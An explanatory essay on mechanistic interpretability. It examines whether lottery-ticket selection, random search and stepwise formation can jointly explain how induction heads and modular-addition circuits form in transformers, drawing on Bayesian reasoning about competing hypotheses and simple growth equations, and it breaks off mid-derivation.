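# Whether lottery-ticket selection, random search and stepwise formation can jointly explain how a transformer learns one behaviour

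## The learning puzzle and the three proposed explanations

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its weights start as random numbers, and it gets its abilities from training, a long series of small automatic adjustments to those weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks carry out, have found recognizable algorithms in small transformers. Some of these algorithms have several steps, and a step can be useless on its own. It is therefore odd that training ever puts the steps together, since each small adjustment has to improve the network's performance immediately.

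Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, offered three explanations. They preferred one but suspected that all three contribute. That suspicion is a claim about how networks learn, and it is not obvious what would make it true or false.

### Transformers and gradient descent

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a running sum. Each layer takes the vectors as input and adds its results to them, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the network converts the vectors into scores, called logits, for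 every possible next token.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector there. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives more weight to the positions whose keys match:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

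Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the vector at position $i$. The softmax function turns match scores into shares that add up to one. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information the head carries. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each position separately.

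Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. For each weight, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and by how much. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the directions that lower the loss. Most training uses a random batch of examples at each step, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. If a small change to a weight would not lower the loss now, gradient descent does not adjust that weight, even if it could become useful once other weights have changed.

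### The induction head

A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The best-known circuit in transformers continues repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" occurred earlier in a passage and the current word is "Mrs", the circuit raises the score of "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The circuit requires two heads, a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

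Take the sequence 7 4 2 9 4. The token 4 has occurred before, with 2 after it, so the circuit should predict 2.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Does it match the search for "came after 4"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | 4 | "came after 7" | no |
| 3 | 2 | "came after 4" | yes |
| 4 | 9 | "came after 2" | no |
| 5 | 4 | "came after 9" | no |

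At every position, the previous-token head attends to the position just before and records the token there in the current position's vector. The vector at position 3 therefore encodes both its own token, 2, and the token before it, 4. The induction head acts at position 5, where the current token is 4. Its query looks for positions that came after a 4. Its keys come from the previous-token head's records, so the key at position 3 matches. The head attends to position 3 and copies the token there, which raises the logit for 2.

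The records are necessary because a head that only searched for an earlier 4 would land on position 2, and the vector there contains nothing about what came next. A transformer of this kind carries information only forward. One layer is not enough because the second head has to read what the first has written. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by letting each head blend the key of a token with the key of the token before it, which supplies the missing record without an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, then showed the same improvement in using earlier text as deeper models do.

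For larger networks, where nobody can read the mechanism directly from the weights, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and raise the logit of the token it attends to. Heads that pass the attention part of such a test are common. *Induction Mosaic*, an online chart, shows a score for every head in about 40 open-source models. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) report that the induction heads of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in where they attend when earlier copies of the current token had several successors.

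Induction heads also form suddenly. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a passage with how well it predicts the 50th, a rough measure of how much it uses earlier text. In models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a visible bump there. A sudden improvement in one ability after a period of little visible progress is called a phase change. The team had only 15 saved points for their large models, so the match in timing is coarser there. They had stronger evidence for small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads from the finished network eliminated almost all of the advantage from earlier text.

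The same event occurs in much smaller experiments. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a transformer had to choose the correct label from two in its input. For a while it effectively guessed between them. Then the loss dropped abruptly to near zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. At that point, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Those heads had contributed directly to the output earlier in training, but by the end any contribution they made went through the second layer.

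### Grokking and modular addition

Much of the other evidence about how circuits form comes from arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where results wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours. The numbers were encoded as arbitrary symbols, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. Half of the table was used for training and the rest for testing. The network got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but hardly any of the unseen ones until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for this generalization to unseen examples long after a network has fitted the training examples. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules,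 and also found ways to eliminate it on arithmetic.

Nanda and colleagues distinguished grokking from phase changes, which are easily confused, by training a two-layer transformer to continue repeated stretches in random sequences. When they used fresh sequences at every step, the loss fell in a sharp phase change. The network never saw an example twice, so there was no gap between training and test performance and therefore no grokking. When they used only 512 training examples, the same task produced clear grokking.

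Their main test case was addition modulo 113, that is, the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. They trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP layer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data and then climbed to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the finished network. It has little in common with addition as taught in school:

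1. The network turns each input into an angle, or rather several angles, one for each of a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and $b$ likewise.
2. It adds the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, through the identity $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and the matching identity for the sine. Going around the circle takes care of the remainder.
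3. For every candidate answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.
4. It sums these waves over the frequencies.

The sum is needed because a single wave barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one, which scores 0.998 against 1 at any frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used the frequencies $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With the five waves weighted equally, the right answer scores 5, since every wave peaks there, while an answer that is off by one scores about −2. The network's performance fell to chance when they removed these frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

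They also tracked quantities they call progress measures, which change smoothly while a circuit forms and before the behaviour improves. From these measures, they found that the addition algorithm had been developing well before test accuracy changed.

### Why the circuit should not form

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues ask how gradient descent can learn an algorithm at all. Gradient descent changes a network continuously, through small improvements, whereas an algorithm is made of discrete steps that make sense only together. Their example is the induction head, which searches records written by a previous-token head. Nothing else in the network uses those records, so each head is useless without the other. Before either exists, there is therefore no gradient towards forming either one, and training should never produce the pair.

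In ordinary English, a previous-token head may well be useful on its own, since the second-to-last word helps predict the next one. It has no such use in Nanda and colleagues' repeated-sequence task. In their example, 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, the stretch 8 3 1 9 occurs twice and everything else is random. Knowing which token came before the current one doesn't help predict the next unless something also looks up the earlier occurrence. The loss still fell sharply on this task, and they attribute the fall to the formation of induction heads.

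The puzzle rests on three premises: neither head exists at the start, each head is useless without the other, and training changes the weights only in the direction the gradient points. If all three were true, the circuit would never form. It does form, so at least one premise must be false, and each of the proposed explanations rejects a different one.

### Three ways out

According to the lottery-ticket explanation, an untrained network already contains rough versions of useful circuits. Nanda and colleagues take the name from a 2018 hypothesis by Frankle and Carbin about useful subnetworks in a network's starting weights. On their account, every layer of an untrained network is a jumble of many overlapping partial components, and the output is an average over many rough circuits that interfere with each other. A few of these circuits happen to reduce the loss a little. Over many steps,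 the gradients for a useful circuit are very noisy but have a consistent direction, while those for a useless circuit average out to zero. SGD therefore strengthens the useful circuits and suppresses the rest.

The random-search explanation, which Nanda and colleagues call a random walk, does not assume that training only follows the gradient. In this account, the weights move without direction until they happen to form a partial previous-token head and a partial induction head that work together somewhat. The pair then lowers the loss, and gradient descent completes both heads.

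Their third candidate, which they call evolution, is that the parts form step by step, and each is useful when it appears. They compare this with the evolution of the eye. A light-detecting membrane is useful by itself, and a lens, which would be useless alone, improves it. Similarly, one head in a transformer might form because it helps with something simpler, and the other might then build on it.

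Nanda and colleagues find lottery tickets "the most explanatory" of the three. They argue that evolution cannot fully explain the circuit, because neither head is useful on its own in the random-token task, and that a random walk seems too unlikely to find so intricate a circuit. In their version of the lottery-ticket explanation, an induction head could be slightly useful when paired with a first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, because the previous token is among those the first-layer head copies. Gradient descent can then strengthen both heads. As each head improves, improving the other helps more, so progress speeds up, which would also explain why the change looks sudden from outside.

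They then qualify this verdict by writing, "we suspect that all explanations contribute to the entire picture". As an example, they suppose that a random walk leads the head with evenly spread attention to attend slightly more to the previous token than to the others. This combines the random-walk and lottery-ticket explanations but not evolution, and they don't describe a case in which all three operate together.

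Nanda et al. offer the three explanations as speculation, in an appendix titled "Further speculations on grokking". Nanda had already labelled this part speculative in an earlier version that he put online in 2022. They ran no experiment to separate the three explanations. For a single circuit in a single network, the evidence would have to show how much of its formation depends on the starting weights, how much on chance during training, and how much on the order in which the parts became useful. It would also have to show whether these contributions can be separated at all.

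## When two explanations compete and when they combine

Nanda and colleagues can be right that all three explanations contribute only if all three can be true of the same circuit. That depends on how much each explanation covers. For example, "Training found this circuit by luck" could mean that luck alone produced the circuit, or only that the circuit would have formed later without luck.

### Strong and weak versions

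Each explanation has a strong version, in which one process produced the circuit and the other two made no difference, and a weak version, in which that process made some difference.

The strong lottery-ticket claim is that the starting weights contained a rough circuit that already lowered the loss slightly, and training strengthened it. The weak claim is that with other starting weights the circuit would have formed later, in different heads, or not at all. For random search, the strong claim is that undirected movement of the weights created a half-working circuit where there had been nothing useful. The weak claim is that this movement helped one of the circuit's parts develop before any gradient favoured it. The strong stepwise claim is that every part lowered the loss when it appeared, so gradient descent could build the circuit from almost any starting weights without luck. The weak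 claim is that at least one part was useful early and made another part easier to form.

Lottery-ticket selection and random search exclude each other only in their strong versions, in which the other process made no difference. A network could contain a good rough circuit and also have enough training noise to find one by luck. Either process would then have been sufficient on its own.

Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, points out that a hypothesis with several joint causes seems to entail a hypothesis with one of those causes, rather than exclude it. If all three processes contributed to an induction head, then lottery tickets contributed. Evidence that the starting weights matter is therefore not evidence against Nanda and colleagues' suspicion, though the claim that only the starting weights mattered does conflict with it.

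### Which circuit, when, and in what order

The three explanations are also partly about different things. Lottery-ticket selection mainly concerns which circuit a network ends up with, random search concerns when the circuit forms, and stepwise formation concerns the order in which its parts appear.

Networks trained on the same task can learn different circuits, as modular addition shows. A network that adds modulo 113 can use any of 56 frequencies, and it needs only a few. Nanda and colleagues trained three networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The runs had the same settings but different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. The finished networks used nine, eight and eight frequencies, and no frequency appeared in all three. A difference in the starting weights might explain why one network used frequency 17 and another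 used 19, but it would not explain the order in which the waves in the input layer and the parts that combine them formed.

Harman's *Competition for Evidential Support* (1989) gives an example with the same structure. A detective considers whether Albert died because he was strangled, he was poisoned, his heart stopped, or no oxygen reached his brain. Strangling and poisoning normally compete, but strangling and lack of oxygen do not, because strangling kills by cutting off oxygen. Ernst Mayr and Niko Tinbergen drew a similar distinction in biology, for example between how a bird's body produces its song and why natural selection favoured singing.

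The three explanations still conflict over what gave training its first usable push towards a pair of heads that need each other. In lottery-ticket selection it was a fragment in the starting weights, in random search it was a lucky drift, and in stepwise formation it was an earlier use for one of the heads. A strong version of any of these answers rules out the other two.

### Telling a lottery ticket from a lucky find

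Lottery-ticket selection and random search are the hardest explanations to tell apart. In a comment on the earlier online version, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* by Nanda and Lieberum (2022), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't sure how the two differed. In both, he said, the sudden improvement comes from gradients that accelerate once weak versions of all the parts are in place. Nanda agreed that it is hard to distinguish a winning ticket in the starting weights from one that training reaches by chance within the first 200 steps, and said the evidence is fairly weak.

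A small calculation shows why, again using the sequence 7 4 2 9 4, where the right prediction is 2. In the rough circuit that Nanda and colleagues describe, with evenly spread attention in the first layer, the first head writes a blend of all the tokens so far at each position. Suppose the second head scores each position by how much of the token 4 its blend contains.

| Position | Token | Share of 4 in the blend, even attention | Share of 4, previous token weighted double |
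|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With even attention, the correct position, 3, scores 0.33. This is barely above the average of 0.30, and position 4 scores higher. If the first head gives the previous token double weight, position 3 scores highest. In this example, the switch happens when the previous token's weight passes √2, or about 1.41, times that of any other token. So a modest lean towards the previous token is enough to make a nearly useless circuit find the right position.

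If the lean towards one head was already in the starting weights, the circuit was a lottery ticket. If noise produced the lean during the first 200 steps, training found the circuit by random search. The rest of training is the same in both cases, including the shape of the loss curve. An experimenter could still tell the two apart by training again from the same starting weights with the examples in a different order. A lean in the starting weights should favour the same head again, while noise should favour different heads in different runs.

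Nanda's favourite evidence for lottery tickets came from Eric Michaud, a co-author of *Omnigrok*. After training on modular addition, the vectors that represent the numbers form a circle when plotted along their two main axes. Michaud plotted the untrained vectors along the same axes, and they already looked roughly like a circle. This fits the idea that training strengthened something already in the network, but the losing frequencies were there too. The network in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment represents 113 numbers by vectors with 128 entries. Random vectors of that size are linearly independent with probability one, so for each of the 56 frequencies there are axes along which the untrained vectors form a perfect circle. The lottery-ticket explanation therefore requires the winning frequencies to have had some advantage at the start, for instance because the later layers already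 responded to them more strongly.

*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an online essay, points out that SGD may not find or focus on well-performing subnetworks even when they exist in the starting weights. The same caution applies to *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, in which subnetworks taken from the generalizing phase of training significantly shortened the delay before generalization. Selecting a subnetwork at that stage uses information about how training progressed, so the result shows that the right structure helps, but not whether the untrained network was already biased toward it.

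Kokotajlo also questioned why training on modular addition would strengthen a circuit that is still too weak to be useful, since the training includes weight decay, a constant pressure on weights to shrink. Nanda thought that the network weakens its memorized answers at the same time, which would offset the growth of the new circuit's weights, but he said he hadn't looked deeply enough to be confident.

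### Rivals and complements

Two explanations that are logically compatible can still compete. Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, distinguish two ways. Hypotheses compete directly if one makes the other less likely before any evidence comes in. A detective who knows that Smith and Jones are sworn enemies will doubt that they carried out a robbery together. Hypotheses compete indirectly if accepting one weakens the support that the evidence gives to the other. In Schupbach and Glass's example, an asteroid impact and massive volcanic eruptions could both have happened around the time the dinosaurs died out, and one does little to rule out the other. But some scientists argue that the impact explains the evidence by itself, which makes the volcanic explanation unnecessary.

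This reasoning is called explaining away, and whether it is sound depends on how the causes combine. Let cause A be a useful fragment in the starting weights, cause B a lucky drift early in training, and E the formation of an induction head by some fixed step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A and B are independent and each has a prior probability of 0.3.

In an easy task, either cause is usually enough. E has probability 0.8 with one cause, 0.96 with both and 0 with neither. Once someone observes E, the probability of A is

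$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{0.3\,(0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.96)}{0.4224}=\frac{0.2544}{0.4224}\approx 0.60$$

where 0.4224 is the overall probability of E. If it then turns out that B also acted, the probability of A falls to

$$P(A\mid B,E)=\frac{0.3\times 0.96}{0.3\times 0.96+0.7\times 0.8}\approx 0.34$$

The drift has explained the circuit, and the case for the fragment is almost back to where it started.

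In a hard task, the circuit (E) needs both a fragment (A) and drift (B). E has probability 0.9 when both are present and 0.05 otherwise. Observing E raises the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.72, and learning that B acted raises it further, to 0.89. Drift would have achieved little without a fragment to work on, so evidence of drift is now evidence for the fragment.

Two explanations are rivals, relative to a piece of evidence, if accepting one lowers the probability of the other. They are complementary if accepting one raises it. For independent causes, Schupbach and Glass give a condition that amounts to comparing two products. A and B are rivals if

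$$P(E\mid \text{both})\times P(E\mid \text{neither}) < P(E\mid \text{only }A)\times P(E\mid \text{only }B)$$

and complementary if the inequality goes the other way. The easy task gives 0 against 0.64, and the hard task gives 0.045 against 0.0025. In one of Schupbach and Glass's own examples, the evidence has probability 0.8 with both causes and 0.08 with neither. Two equally strong causes then become rivals once each alone gives the evidence a probability above about 0.25, the square root of 0.8 × 0.08.

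Whether lottery tickets and random search compete or combine therefore depends on the network and on the evidence being explained. They could compete in a wide network with many heads, where either is enough, and combine in a narrow one that needs both. If nearly every run eventually forms an induction head, all four probabilities are close to 1 and the two products are almost equal, so the circuit's existence is almost no evidence about its causes. More specific facts are more informative, such as which head became the induction head, or at which step.

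The calculation assumes that the causes are independent. An experimenter can guarantee this for starting weights and data order by giving them separate seeds. Stepwise formation may not be independent of the starting weights, because they may affect which part becomes useful first. The causes in the dinosaur case may not be independent either. Schupbach and Glass cite 2015 work by Renne and colleagues, who argue that the impact accelerated the volcanic eruptions.

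#### Why "most explanatory" is a difficult claim

Nanda and colleagues rank lottery tickets first, which makes the explanations compete because only one can be first. Schupbach and Glass discuss the same move in the debate over the dinosaurs' extinction, where someone might replace "there was an impact" with "the impact was the primary cause". Hypotheses about the primary cause exclude each other, but they are not the hypotheses that scientists were originally comparing.

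A ranking also requires each cause to have its own share of the effect, and such shares may not exist. In the hard task, the two causes together raise the probability of the circuit from 0.05 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85. Removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so by that measure each cause is responsible for 100% of it and the shares add up to 200%. In the easy task, A adds 0.8 if it comes first but only 0.16 if B is already present. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on whether the other is present.

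The usual form of inference to the best explanation adds to the problem because it allows only one explanation to be accepted. Schupbach (2023), in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, discusses objections to this rule, including that several hypotheses may deserve acceptance together. Philosophers call the result a conjunctive explanation. Schupbach (2019) proposes keeping the form of the inference but rethinking the list of candidates. One way to do that here is to list combinations of the three processes, each of which may or may not have contributed. This gives eight possibilities: none of them, each alone, three pairs, and all three. These possibilities exclude each other, and Nanda and colleagues' suspicion is one of them.

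Leaving out the combinations can cause us to miss hypotheses that are probably true. Schupbach and Glass simulated ten million cases at each of several degrees of direct competition, on a scale from −1 to 1, and chose between two hypotheses as if only one could be true. When competition was close to its maximum, this method identified nearly all the hypotheses that were more likely true than false. It identified under 75% of them at a degree of 0.3, and 35% when the two hypotheses practically implied each other.

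### Is a random walk too unlikely?

The target for a random walk is larger than Nanda and colleagues suggest when they argue that an induction circuit takes up too small a region in the space of possible weights for the walk to hit. By their own description, the walk only has to reach a half-formed circuit that gradient descent can complete, and in the example above a moderate lean in one head was enough. There are also many targets. A network with eight heads in each of two layers has 64 possible pairs of a previous-token head and an induction head. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of becoming usable early in training, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The 1% is made up, but Nanda and colleagues need an estimate of this kind to support their argument, and they don't offer one.

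They also appeal to their progress measures for modular addition. In the main run, the network memorized its training examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data, built the addition algorithm between 1,400 and 9,400, and removed the memorized answers between 9,400 and 14,000. Test performance improved only in the last period. This is good evidence against the idea that the network searched at random for nearly 10,000 passes and then found the algorithm by chance. It is much weaker evidence about the role of chance in the first 1,400 passes, before the measures showed any sign of the algorithm.

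A better argument is that they trained the addition network on its entire training set at every step, so the updates contained no gradient noise, the variation that comes from using a random batch of examples. Their networks still consistently learned to generalize across five seeds. Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for modular addition, which seriously undermines the strong version of random search if noise is what drives the walk. The result doesn't carry over to induction heads, because the fresh sequences in the repeated-sequence task do produce noise.

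The lottery-ticket explanation requires the starting weights to contain a rough version of the circuit that later forms. In training without noise, the starting weights and the choice of training examples determine everything that follows. But they can determine which circuit forms without containing a rough version of it, much as a ball's exact position on a ridge determines which valley it rolls into. Evidence that the starting weights affect which circuit forms is therefore not enough to support the lottery-ticket explanation.

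### Do random tokens leave no useful first step?

Nanda and colleagues argue against stepwise formation on the grounds that neither head could have come first in their random-token task. They are right about the previous-token head, but they treat the induction head as indivisible. A head both selects positions and copies something from them, and the copying is useful long before the head selects the right position.

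Suppose that a sequence contains 50 distinct tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and then repeats all 50. A network that has learned nothing gives each token in the vocabulary the same probability, so its loss on the repeat is ln 1000 = 6.91 nats per token. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 50 tokens already in the context has a loss of ln 50 = 3.91. This is 3 nats, or 43%, lower, and it requires no information about the order of the tokens. One head that spreads its attention evenly and copies what it finds can get close to this loss. If the network could also rule out tokens that have already appeared in the repeat, the average loss would fall to ln(50!)/50, or about 2.97.

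So random data offers a useful first step. The early guessing between two labels in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* looks like the same kind of step. Once a second-layer head copies tokens into the output, any change that directs its attention to a better position lowers the loss, so the first layer's records become useful.

The size of this step depends on the data. With a vocabulary of V tokens and n distinct tokens in the context, favouring the context lowers the loss by ln(V/n). In Nanda and colleagues' printed example, six different digit tokens occur before the repeat. If the vocabulary were just the ten digits, the reduction would be ln(10/6), or about 0.5 nats. If every token in the vocabulary appeared once before the repeat, the reduction would be zero. An experimenter could use such data to remove the first step and see whether the induction head still forms.

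Copying gives only one half of the induction head an early use, so it isn't enough to support the strong stepwise explanation. The previous-token head still has no early use, and something else must explain its initial bias towards the previous token. The starting weights could give one particular head a slight bias, and noise could strengthen it until the second head attends to the right position. All three processes would then contribute to one circuit: copying forms first because it is useful by itself, the starting weights favour a certain first-layer head, and chance affects how soon that head becomes good enough. An induction head could form this way, but nothing so far shows that this is how it usually happens.

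### What each explanation predicts

The strong versions make different predictions about training runs. Under random search, for example, if the chance of finding a half-working circuit is small and the same at every step, the waiting times follow a geometric distribution. Their standard deviation is then almost as large as their mean, and a run that has gone a long time without finding one is no closer to success than a run that has just begun. The weak versions predict only that changing the relevant factor has some effect, so several of them can be true at once.

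| | Lottery tickets alone | Random search alone | Stepwise formation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting weights, same data order | A different head pair or set of frequencies wins | No systematic link between early fragments and the winner | The same stages occur, perhaps in different heads |
| Same starting weights, new data order | The same circuit wins at about the same time | The winner and the time both change | The same stages occur, as long as the data still reward the first part |
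| Timing | Growth from the first steps, sooner if the initial fragment is stronger | No progress before the find, and widely scattered waiting times | A separate improvement for each part |
| Order of parts | Both heads strengthen together | No useful part before the lucky combination | The same order in every run, with each early part useful by itself |

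## Theory: equations for how a circuit grows

Nanda and colleagues describe in words how two weak heads could strengthen each other. Simple equations can make this description precise, and they show that the outcome depends heavily on how many parts a circuit has.

### A race between two circuits

Suppose a network needs an output of 1 and has two circuits that could supply it. Each circuit has $k$ parts, and its output is the product of their strengths, so a circuit with a missing part outputs nothing. For simplicity, every part of circuit 1 has the same strength $s_1$, and every part of circuit 2 has strength $s_2$. The loss is

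$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - s_1^k - s_2^k\right)^2$$

Gradient descent changes each part in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss. Strengthening one part by a small amount raises the circuit's output by that amount times the product of the other $k-1$ parts. The benefit of the extra output is proportional to the remaining error, $E = 1 - s_1^k - s_2^k$. Up to a constant, which only sets the unit of time, each circuit therefore grows as

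$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i^{\,k-1}\,E$$

For an induction head, $k = 3$ is a reasonable simplification, because *What needs to go right for an induction head?* breaks the circuit into five computations and groups them into three interacting subcircuits.

If a circuit has two or more parts and all of them have zero strength, the equation gives no growth, which is Nanda and colleagues' puzzle. But any positive strength, however small, is enough to start growth, so the circuit doesn't have to work noticeably at the beginning.

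The remaining error $E$ appears in both circuits' equations, so dividing one by the other cancels it and gives a quantity that stays constant during training. For $k=2$ this quantity is the ratio $s_1/s_2$. For $k=3$ it is the difference $1/s_2 - 1/s_1$, because $1/s$ falls at the rate $E$ in both circuits. The table shows what happens when circuit 1 starts at 0.02 and circuit 2 at 0.01, with and without an early random kick that lifts circuit 2 to 0.03.

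| Parts per circuit | Constant during training | Final output shares, circuits 1 and 2 | Final shares after the kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_1 - s_2$ | 50.5% and 49.5% | 49.5% and 50.5% |
| 2 | $s_1 / s_2$ | 80% and 20% | 31% and 69% |
| 3 | $1/s_2 - 1/s_1$ | over 99.99% and under 0.01% | 0.02% and 99.98% |

In the three-part case the constant is 100 − 50 = 50. Circuit 1 ends with a strength of almost exactly 1, so $1/s_2$ ends near 51 and $s_2$ near 0.0196. Circuit 2 has nearly doubled in strength, but its output is the cube of its strength, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. It stopped growing because circuit 1 removed the error that drove the growth of both, not because anything suppressed it.

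Under the same equation, the improvement looks sudden. With three parts, $1/s_1$ falls from 50 by about one per unit of time. After 45 units, $s_1$ is 0.2, the output is 0.008, and the loss has fallen by less than 2%. The output passes one half a little over four units later. A plot of the loss would therefore show a long plateau and then a drop, even though $1/s_1$ falls steadily from the first step.

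### Selection, chance and mutual reinforcement in the model

Selection acts through the starting strengths. Without noise, the circuit that starts stronger wins, and with three parts it wins almost completely. This is the strong version of the lottery-ticket explanation.

The kick represents chance, and its effect depends on when it comes. At the start, a kick of just over 0.01 is enough for circuit 2 to overtake. The lead then widens. By time 40, circuit 1 has reached 0.1 and circuit 2 only 0.017, so the kick needed has grown to 0.083. A kick of 0.02 changes the winner only if it comes before about time 19, long before any progress is visible in the loss. The equation depends only on a circuit's current strength, not on how it got there, which fits well with Nanda's remark that he could hardly distinguish a ticket in the starting weights from one found within 200 steps.

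In the same model, selection and chance can therefore be competing explanations or can work together. Either a head start of 0.02 or a kick of 0.02 would lift circuit 2 from 0.01 past its competitor, so evidence of one makes the other less necessary to explain the win. Neither a head start of 0.006 nor a kick of 0.006 would be enough alone, but together they bring circuit 2 to 0.022 and it wins.

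The factor $s^{k-1}$ represents mutual reinforcement. Each part grows faster as the others get stronger, which turns a small lead into complete dominance. A circuit with one part has no such factor, so its small lead stays small.

We can also use the model to answer Kokotajlo's question about weight decay, at least for circuits this simple. If decay shrinks every strength at a rate $\lambda s$, a three-part circuit grows early in training only if $s^2 > \lambda s$, which means $s > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.015$, the circuit that starts at 0.02 grows and the one that starts at 0.01 shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.025$, both shrink, and the network never learns the behaviour unless something else helps. A two-part circuit grows at first however weak it is, as long as $\lambda$ is below 1.

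What the model doesn't have is an ordered first step. All parts of a circuit grow together and none is useful alone. Adding one requires a reward for a single part, such as the benefit of copying tokens from the context before the head knows where to look. Let $b$ be the strength of copying, $a$ the strength of attention to the right position, and $c$ the benefit of copying with evenly spread attention. If the output is $b(c+a)$, the growth equations become

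$$\frac{db}{dt} = (c+a)\,E, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = b\,E$$

The circuit can now form even if $a$ and $b$ both start at exactly zero. With $c = 0.1$, copying reaches 0.05 by time 0.5, when attention is still at 0.013, and attention grows only because copying grew first. With $c = 0$, both stay at zero. So an early use for one part can take the place of the fragment in the starting weights, and it also determines which part grows first.

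The original model, with its separate circuits, predicts one winner. Letting circuits share a part changes that prediction, which matters for real induction heads. Suppose two second-layer heads, with strengths $b_1$ and $b_2$, use the same previous-token head, with strength $a$, so that the output is $a(b_1+b_2)$. Both second-layer heads then grow at the same rate, $aE$, so the difference between them stays fixed while both get stronger. This may explain a result from *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes that result as many heads developing induction-like behaviour gradually, with contributions that largely add up.

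### Modular addition as a lottery inside each neuron

The race above is invented. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derive a similar one from the loss of a network that learns to add. Their network isn't a transformer. It has one hidden layer of $M$ neurons and no attention, and it computes a score for each candidate answer $j$ as

$$f(x,y)[j] = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \xi_m[j]\;\sigma\big(\theta_m[x] + \theta_m[y]\big)$$

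Neuron $m$ has an input weight $\theta_m[x]$ for every number $x$ and an output weight $\xi_m[j]$ for every answer $j$. The activation function $\sigma$ is the nonlinear step between the input and output weights. The main experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and most of the proofs use the square function.

He and colleagues trained 512 such neurons to add modulo 23, using all 529 possible pairs. Any list of 23 weights is a sum of waves with 11 different frequencies plus a constant, so a random neuron starts as a mixture of all 11. After training, every neuron had essentially one frequency left, and the network as a whole used all 11.

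Each frequency $k$ in a neuron has a magnitude $\alpha$ and a phase $\phi$ in the input weights, and a magnitude $\beta$ and a phase $\psi$ in the output weights. The phase is how far the wave is shifted along the number line. In a neuron with a single frequency $\omega$, squaring the sum of the two input waves produces a wave in $x+y$ with phase $2\phi$. Multiplying this by the output wave gives a term proportional to $\cos(\omega(x+y-j) + 2\phi - \psi)$, which peaks at the right answer only if $\psi = 2\phi$. The difference $D = 2\phi - \psi$ is the neuron's misalignment at that frequency.

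While all weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. He and colleagues show that each neuron then changes almost independently of the others:

$$\frac{d\theta[j]}{dt} \approx 2p\sum_k \alpha_k\beta_k\cos(\omega_k j + \psi_k - \phi_k), \qquad \frac{d\xi[j]}{dt} \approx p\sum_k \alpha_k^2\cos(\omega_k j + 2\phi_k)$$

Here $p$ is the modulus. The gradient pushes the input wave towards phase $\psi-\phi$ and the output wave towards phase $2\phi$. If $\psi = 2\phi$ already, both pushes line up with the existing waves and simply enlarge them. Otherwise they also rotate the waves into alignment. For each frequency separately, this gives

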